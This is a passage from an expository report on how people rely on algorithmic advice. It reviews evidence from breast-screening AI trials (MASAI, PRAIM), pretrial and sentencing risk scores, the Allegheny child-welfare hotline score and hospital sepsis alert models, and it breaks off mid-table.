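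### Why reader studies can mislead even without software

Radiologists may read differently in an experiment than in the clinic, a difference called the laboratory effect. Gur and colleagues (2008) tested for it without detection software. They had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms that each had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen, and compared their decisions with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

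Radiologists may perform worse in experiments than in the clinic partly because experiments lack real stakes. The choice of cases could also explain some of the gap, since archives mostly contain cancers that the clinic's radiologists caught, which makes the original readings look good. Whatever the cause, a reader study could exaggerate the value of software by comparing it with radiologists who are performing below their usual standard.

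Reader studies also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. In the 2014 study of specialists and trainees, 30 of the 100 sets of images showed cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how this affects the share of cancers that radiologists miss. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session.

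This is the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. It and the laboratory effect can both hold, even though radiologists did better in the laboratory in one study and worse in the other, because the studies used different measures. Gur and colleagues considered both sensitivity and specificity, while the 30% and 12% are only rates of missed cancers. A radiologist who expects many cancers will probably call more images suspicious, and so miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. She could therefore catch more cancers in an experiment and still be worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

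The prevalence of cancer also changes how likely an alert is to be correct. Suppose software raises an alert on 80% of mammograms with cancer and on 10% of those without. If half the women have cancer, as in the session run by Evans and colleagues, 89% of the alerts are correct. If five in a thousand have cancer, about 4% are correct. A sensible radiologist would therefore follow most alerts in the laboratory and be sceptical of them in the clinic, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The value of *r* from a reader study with many cancers could be far too high for routine screening, even if the study measured it perfectly.

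### The MASAI trial: software that decides how many people look

In Sweden, as in Britain, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening with an AI system called Transpara.

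Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas, much like those from CAD. Most women in the AI group therefore had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. If the software had been useless, the group's detection rate should have fallen.

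It rose instead. The table combines results from three analyses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection results from a later one. The last three rows come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

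| | AI group | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, interim | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Recall rate, interim | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily benefit women. Some small growths would never have caused problems, so treating them harms women needlessly. If screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between rounds.

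The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly could. The trial gives good evidence that replacing a second reader in this way did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that the AI reduced them.

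The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Radiologists found about 1.4 more per thousand women in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per thousand. So without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

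### How much still depended on reliance

A developer could predict the saving in radiologists' time from stored images by measuring how often the software gives each score, because the saving doesn't depend on whether radiologists agree with the AI. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the top score, and one reads the rest. If a tenth of the women get the top score, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial's reading workload fell by 44%.

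Finding the additional cancers depended more on people, because only radiologists could recall a woman. The software labelled 1.2% of examinations in the interim analysis as extra high risk, and these contained 55.7% of the cancers found in the AI group. Springer Medicine reports that radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. It gives a detection rate of 277.6 cancers per thousand of these examinations, which implies a total of about 490 examinations. So radiologists recalled fewer than two in five women even when the AI gave its strongest warning. But 72% of the women they recalled had cancer, so they were not choosing at random.

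These warnings were also much easier to take seriously than CAD marks. More than one in four warnings were for women in whom radiologists found cancer, whereas CAD marked most healthy women's mammograms. Better standalone accuracy may therefore also have changed how radiologists relied on the software, by making warnings rare enough to deserve attention.

Sorting could also create a new kind of reliance. A radiologist might read a mammogram less carefully because she knows the AI gave it a low risk score, or more carefully because she knows no colleague will check it. The trial can't separate these effects, or show how much of the benefit came from sorting and how much from the marks, because the AI group had both. Wrong marks can do harm. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, false suggestions led even experienced radiologists to misjudge mammograms.

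The ScreenTrustCAD study, also in Sweden, used AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, and that examinations above a set risk score went to a meeting where radiologists decided whom to recall. The AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Reliance on the AI could affect the recall decisions at the meeting, but not the initial readings.

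### PRAIM: when radiologists could choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of a different system in Germany, where two radiologists also read each mammogram. PRAIM covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use their ordinary software or a viewer with AI, so the women were not randomised. The company Vara made the AI viewer, and some of its staff were among the researchers. A woman counted as part of the AI group if either radiologist used the AI viewer.

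The viewer tagged more than half of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% that the AI rated most suspicious. The radiologist first judged these examinations without help. If she judged one to be clear, the viewer then showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. This order makes it possible to measure how often the advice changed a decision, as in the laboratory studies where people answered first.

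In the AI group, the alert appeared for 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least one cancer was present for every eleven alerts shown. The researchers don't yet know how many women had cancer when radiologists rejected the alert, but they plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the 48% measures only adherence, and the rejections could include both correct self-reliance and under-reliance.

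After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per thousand against 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. It is therefore unclear how much the women will benefit. Fenton and colleagues had found a similar shift towards ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD.

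The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists went through the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because, for a while, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together, and because annotations did not transfer well between programs when radiologists met to discuss suspicious cases. These problems were unrelated to the AI's accuracy, and no test on stored images would have revealed them. But they meant that radiologists often avoided the AI on the cases where an alert might have helped. In the comparison group, the AI had identified 3,140 examinations suspicious enough for the safety net, and no radiologist saw those alerts.

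Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per thousand, and the AI group had more recalls, at 44.5 per thousand against 38.4. The adjustment gave most weight to examinations that their radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI. Several checks supported this method, including one that looked for an effect where none should exist and found almost none. Still, PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because its result depends so heavily on the adjustment.

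PRAIM's figures also allow a rough check for over-reliance on the "normal" tag. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group, or about 1.3 and 2.3 per ten thousand. If the two sets of women were otherwise alike, seeing the tag may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. The difference could easily be due to chance, given the small numbers, or to which radiologists used the viewer. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which one would not expect if they were reading carelessly. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss cancers, the number is small compared with the 204 cancers diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert.

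### How close the offline predictions came

Leibig and colleagues (2022) had tested PRAIM's approach on stored mammograms. On its own, their AI was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when they simulated letting it decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to a radiologist, sensitivity rose by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. They were right that the combination would help, which someone comparing only standalone scores would have missed.

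The offline results seem to have underestimated the number of additional cancers. A gain of 2.6 percentage points on a sensitivity of around 85% means finding about 3% more cancers, whereas PRAIM found 17.6% more. Part of the reason is that offline evaluation relies on stored records. If the AI flags a woman whom radiologists passed as clear, and nobody diagnosed her with cancer during follow-up, the flag counts as a false alarm, even if a biopsy at the time would have found a tumour. In live use, radiologists can investigate the flag and find the tumour. However, some of the additional cancers may have been better left undetected.

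The offline results were too optimistic about interval cancers if read as a forecast. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. If radiologists could have confirmed all of those interval cancers, the rate in MASAI might have fallen by nearly half instead of by 12%. But a high score doesn't show a radiologist what to look for, and some of those tumours may have been too faint to justify a recall. The 45.0%, like CAD's 77%, is an upper limit on what people could achieve with the software.

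The newer AI studies came much closer to their offline predictions than CAD did, but this can't be credited entirely to having software sort the cases. The software was also more accurate, and European programmes, unlike American ones, have two readers, and they recall far fewer women. No study has varied these factors separately. PRAIM does offer some support for sorting. The researchers calculated that if no radiologist had read any examination tagged normal, the AI group's detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the comparison group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

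But the more a programme leaves to the software, the more it depends on the software remaining accurate on its own in each clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran it in shadow mode on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, where the images differed enough from the stored ones that they needed to reset its thresholds. If a programme used such a system to sort cases without resetting the thresholds, the wrong women could lose their second reader, even if the radiologists relied on the AI sensibly.

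## Risk scores for judges and child-protection workers

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to jail before trial and how long sentences should be, and some child-protection agencies use them to help decide which families to investigate. A risk score is the estimated likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date or a new arrest, calculated from records of past cases. Researchers who tested these scores on past cases predicted large benefits. When courts adopted the scores, judges only partly followed them, and later studies found little of the predicted benefit.

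### The bail simulation in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial by predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could predict this better than judges. They trained an algorithm on cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record, and then used it to rank defendants by risk.

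In Kleinberg and colleagues' policy simulation, the algorithm's ranking replaces the judges' choices. If the city jailed the same share of defendants as before but always chose the riskiest, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If it held crime constant, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but they found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and found that the city could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

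The simulation assumes that the court follows the ranking in every case. In the formula for team accuracy, this sets *r* to 1 and *s* to 0, because the judge accepts all the algorithm's corrections and all its mistakes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) points out that most economic research on these tools had implicitly made the same assumption, although courts generally leave the final decision to a person.

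### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Even the algorithm's standalone accuracy is hard to measure here because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. This is called the selective-labels problem. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him.

Missing outcomes can also bias an offline test, because judges act on information that the records omit. Suppose two men have the same short criminal record, and a judge jails one because he threatens a witness in the courtroom but releases the other, who is calm. The stored cases show an outcome only for the calm man. An algorithm trained on them will rate both men as low risk, and an offline test that doesn't correct for the missing information will count releasing both as a success.

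Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80 out of 100, of whom 14 fail to appear. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented four missed appearances. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and have the algorithm pick the ten it rates riskiest. If six of those ten failed to appear, jailing them would have prevented six missed appearances, compared with the strict judge's four.

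This comparison works only for simulating decisions to jail more people. To simulate releasing someone whom a judge had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how that person would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. The estimate is too optimistic if judges had good reasons for jailing people that don't appear in the records. The researchers checked how much this could affect the results and still found potentially large gains. The simulation is therefore fairly strong evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than the judges did, but it provides no evidence about what a judge would do after seeing the ranking.

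### How partial adherence changes the forecast

The forecast depends heavily on which advice judges take. Suppose, for example, that the algorithm would change 200 decisions. It would release 100 people whom judges now jail, each with a 10% chance of failing to appear in court, and jail 100 whom judges now release, each with a 50% chance.

| How judges use the advice | Change in number jailed | Change in missed appearances |
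|---|---|---|
| Follow all of it | 0 | −40 |
| Follow a random half of each kind | 0 | −20 |
| Release the 100 low-risk people but jail nobody extra | −100 | +10 |
| Release the 100 low-risk people but spare 60 of the high-risk people because they are young | −60 | −10 |

The algorithm is equally accurate in every row. Judges who follow half of its advice can get half of the benefit or slightly increase missed appearances, depending on which half they follow.

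### Kentucky: a change that faded

In 2011, Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions and recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied the effect in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed appearances and crimes before trial also increased. This pattern looks more like the third row of the table than the first, though on a much smaller scale.

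Judges also differed widely in how closely they followed risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a consensus that this variation largely explains the tools' disappointing results. It cites earlier work on Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, who found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. These two patterns partly explain why a racial gap in jailing widened after the reform.

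Albright later separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The predictions had not changed, as McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, an account of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can say that release was the recommended course if a released defendant commits a crime. An offline test of the score would give the same result with or without the recommendation, so it would miss this change in judges' behavior.

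### Virginia: judges who would not jail the young

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing. The state wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether judges paid attention to the scores. The tool recommended an alternative to jail or prison for offenders just below a cutoff but not for those just above it. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the effect of the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders whose scores were just high enough to allow a longer sentence received sentences 34% longer than those just below. Still, judges gave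 an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the tool recommended one.

To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentences for offenders who were eligible for the assessment with changes for those who were not. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, so judges seem to have shifted incarceration from people with low scores to people with high scores. Crime should then have fallen if the logic of the New York simulation held, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending declined. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

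Age explains at least part of the failure. Young people reoffend more often, so age was one of the most informative parts of the score, and the score gave it a lot of weight. But judges gave youth less weight than the score did, because they consider young people less to blame and have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. With the assessment in use, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders', and their sentence length rose by 12% relative to older offenders'. If judges had followed every recommendation, these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%.

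Stevenson and Doleac considered other explanations. Incarceration might have cancelled the benefit by making high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but in the data it made them less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing. The score may also have added little to what judges knew. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still sort many offenders by risk. So some of the shortfall probably came from the difficulty of predicting reoffending and would have remained even if judges had followed the score.

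The rules used the assessment for sex offenders only to authorise longer sentences, but their average sentences fell. A low score may have made judges more willing to be lenient by protecting them from political blame if an offender reoffended. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. An offline simulation could have allowed for leniency towards young offenders, since earlier sentences already showed it, but the fall in sex offenders' sentences would have been much harder to foresee.

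### How good are the overrides?

Low adherence is harmless if judges mainly reject the score when it is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this for bail decisions in an American city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would get if it released the same share of defendants, because a judge who jails almost everyone will see little misconduct however badly she chooses. If a judge is skilled at overriding the algorithm, the people she releases should commit less misconduct than the same number chosen by the algorithm.

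*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. An average adherence rate would hide this difference. A court that required every judge to follow the score would improve most judges' predictions but worsen those of its best judges.

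Judges' adherence to recommendations can also change for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so the extra adherence brought little visible benefit. A court that measured reliance only during the campaign would have greatly overestimated its usual level.

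### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The studies so far used changes in policy or differences between judges. Kosuke Imai and colleagues instead ran a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first of its kind. In randomly selected cases, the judge received a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used set of pretrial risk scores. In the other cases, the judge decided without them. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go on a signed promise to return.

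Randomisation helps with the selective-labels problem. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, and the same unknown number *N* in each would commit misconduct if released on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge orders cash bail for 250 people, and 150 of the other 750 commit misconduct, so cash bail went to *N* − 150 of the people who would have committed misconduct. With the score, the judge again orders cash bail for 250, but only 130 of the others commit misconduct, so cash bail went to *N* − 130 such people. That is 20 more, whatever *N* is. The researchers can therefore tell whether the score made the judge's choices more accurate without knowing what each defendant would have done if released.

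In the actual trial, Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The judge often agreed with the score even without seeing it. In 54.1% of the cases decided without the score, the judge chose a signature bond and the hidden recommendation was the same. In another 20.7%, the judge chose a signature bond but the hidden recommendation was cash bail.

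The later analysis also found that the score alone generally did worse than the judge. This does not necessarily contradict the New York simulation, because the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on local cases. The Dane County result also comes from only one county, and cash bail there does not settle whether a defendant stays in jail, since the defendant may be able to pay. The trial gives good reason to doubt that showing judges a score will improve their decisions by default, but it cannot rule out gains from a better score.

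### Wrong scores on the Allegheny hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones social workers should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each call a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the child. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

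For a time, a software fault fed the model incorrect information, often by recording zero where a family had a history, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared both versions with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the county was legally required to investigate.

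| Group of calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Calls that the correct score would label mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Calls that the correct score would label mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
| Calls that the displayed score labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls labelled mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |

Workers did use the tool. They investigated about as many calls as before, probably because the agency's resources limited the number, but chose more of the high-scoring ones. They followed 66% of the mandatory labels and were more likely to reject wrong ones, so they must have followed more than 66% of the correct ones.

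The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. So workers largely avoided the omission errors that pilots had made in the simulator.

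Workers also seem to have had good reasons for their overrides. When social workers investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes matter because the recalculated score is also a prediction and can be wrong, so agreement with it alone would be little evidence that the overrides protected children.

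The study measured the Allegheny workers' resistance to wrong advice while they handled real reports during ordinary shifts, when a wrong decision could leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. Nobody had told the workers to look for planted mistakes, and no ethics board would let researchers plant them. A vignette study, which asks people to judge written descriptions of invented cases, could test the same question more neatly, but neither a vignette nor an offline score can measure resistance under these conditions.

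The study has weaknesses that a vignette study could avoid. The fault did not affect calls at random, and most displayed scores were close to the correct ones. Workers could still open the county's records and see the family history that the model had missed, so these mistakes may have been unusually easy to catch. The workers had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. The data also do not show what each worker would have decided without a score, so the 57% is not a rate of over-reliance, and many of those calls may have deserved investigation anyway.

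In Allegheny, the increase in investigations of high-risk calls persisted through the study period, while in Kentucky and Virginia the effect of the scores faded. Allegheny's requirement for a supervisor's approval may be one reason. Stevenson and Doleac argue that a score is unlikely to change policy unless officials face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. The approval rule was a mild penalty, and workers could still reject many wrong labels.

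### When an override is not a mistake

People may override a score because they know something it leaves out, because they have a goal it does not measure, or because they predict badly. Algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use a model after seeing it err, could lead to more overrides of the last kind.

The Allegheny results support the first explanation, because workers had information from the call and the correct records. The second is clearest in Virginia, where a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about the hotline, where a worker may believe the risk score but know that a social worker visited the family last week.

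Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged that judges might care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so they checked violent crime and racial disparities separately. Stevenson and Doleac reply that judges also want to be lenient towards the young, so earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly. If judges would refuse to jail many young defendants whatever their risk, a tool that only advises judges could not achieve all of the simulated 24.7% reduction in crime.

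The finding that most judges' overrides are no better than random could also have two explanations. The judges may be bad at predicting misconduct, or they may override for reasons unrelated to it, such as a defendant's age or family. Both would count as poor prediction on the measure used by Angelova and colleagues. In the second case, the judges may be making sound decisions by their own standards without reducing misconduct as the tool's buyers expected.

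Other goals probably don't explain everything, though. Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for mistakes that remain after allowing for some differences in what judges want and know. He applied it to New York and estimated that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges may also make mistakes that the test cannot distinguish from a difference in goals.

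## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs have many other causes, so doctors sometimes recognise sepsis late. A sepsis alert interrupts doctors and nurses during other work and prompts them to check a patient they may not have been worried about, whereas a bail risk score informs a decision the judge has to make anyway.

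Many American hospitals run software that uses electronic records to recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Researchers have studied two of these systems closely: the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted, and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins used in five hospitals. The Epic model was much less accurate on new patients than its developer had reported. TREWS was more accurate, and doctors answered most of its alerts.

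### The Epic Sepsis Model on new patients

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The last two rows of the table are derived from the researchers' counts.

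| Measure | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How well the scores rank patients by risk | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Share of patients alerted | Share of all patients whom the model flagged | 18% (6,971 of 38,455) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% (843 of 6,971) |
| Flagged patients per true case | How many patients staff must check to find one with sepsis | About 8 |

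The figure of eight patients per true case counts an alert as correct even if sepsis developed days later. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

Many of the correct alerts were also unnecessary. Wong and colleagues found that only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 38 patients, including those without sepsis, for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

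Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Michigan used a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began. So the gap between the two AUCs comes partly from testing on new patients and partly from changing what the model had to predict. The change in definition matters as much to a hospital as the change in patients, because doctors need to know who is becoming ill, and billing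 codes are entered later.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Doctors' past decisions can reveal the answer to a sepsis model during an offline test, a different problem from bail, where judges' past decisions hid some of the outcomes that researchers needed. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the patient's record, and the model raises its score at 12:20 because it treats antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 1:00. An offline test would count this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes ahead, but the doctor would have learned nothing new from the alert. Researchers call this label leakage.

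Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy depended on predictions made after staff may already have suspected sepsis. They scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of its later predictions. The strictest test kept only predictions made before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest that someone suspects sepsis.

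| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before doctors acted, despite the impressive figure in the first row. The strictest test excluded a lot of data because doctors usually acted early. In 85% of sepsis stays, they placed an order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

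Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's. The strictest evaluation may also slightly underrate the Epic model, since a doctor can order a lactate test without strongly suspecting sepsis. But when the researchers looked only at orders for antibiotics and fluids, the model's AUC was still just 0.55.

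A model's alerts can also come late because its developers trained it to predict the wrong moment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many developers use as the training target. An alert three hours before the patient met that definition would count as early in an offline test, but it would come four hours after the average time at which these clinicians recommended starting antibiotics.

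### A revised model that meets its developer's figures

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

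These figures may still overstate the model's accuracy. It can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of those with sepsis, depending on the site. Staff also saw the alerts during the study. Sepsis-3 as applied here counts a patient only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both, so a false alert could end up counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version was introduced, which suggests this was uncommon.

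According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

The second version's offline results mostly hold up on new patients, unlike the first version's, but most of its alerts are still false. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

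### Why good accuracy still produces false alerts

As with breast cancer, most alerts can be false even when the model is fairly accurate, because sepsis is uncommon. The positive predictive value depends on the model's sensitivity, its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly leaves alone) and the prevalence of sepsis:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

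Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals. Sepsis affects 6.4% of patients at one and 1.8% at the other, the highest and lowest rates among the four health systems after the exclusions.

| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 6.4% | Prevalence 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 640 | 180 |
| Correct alerts | 384 | 108 |
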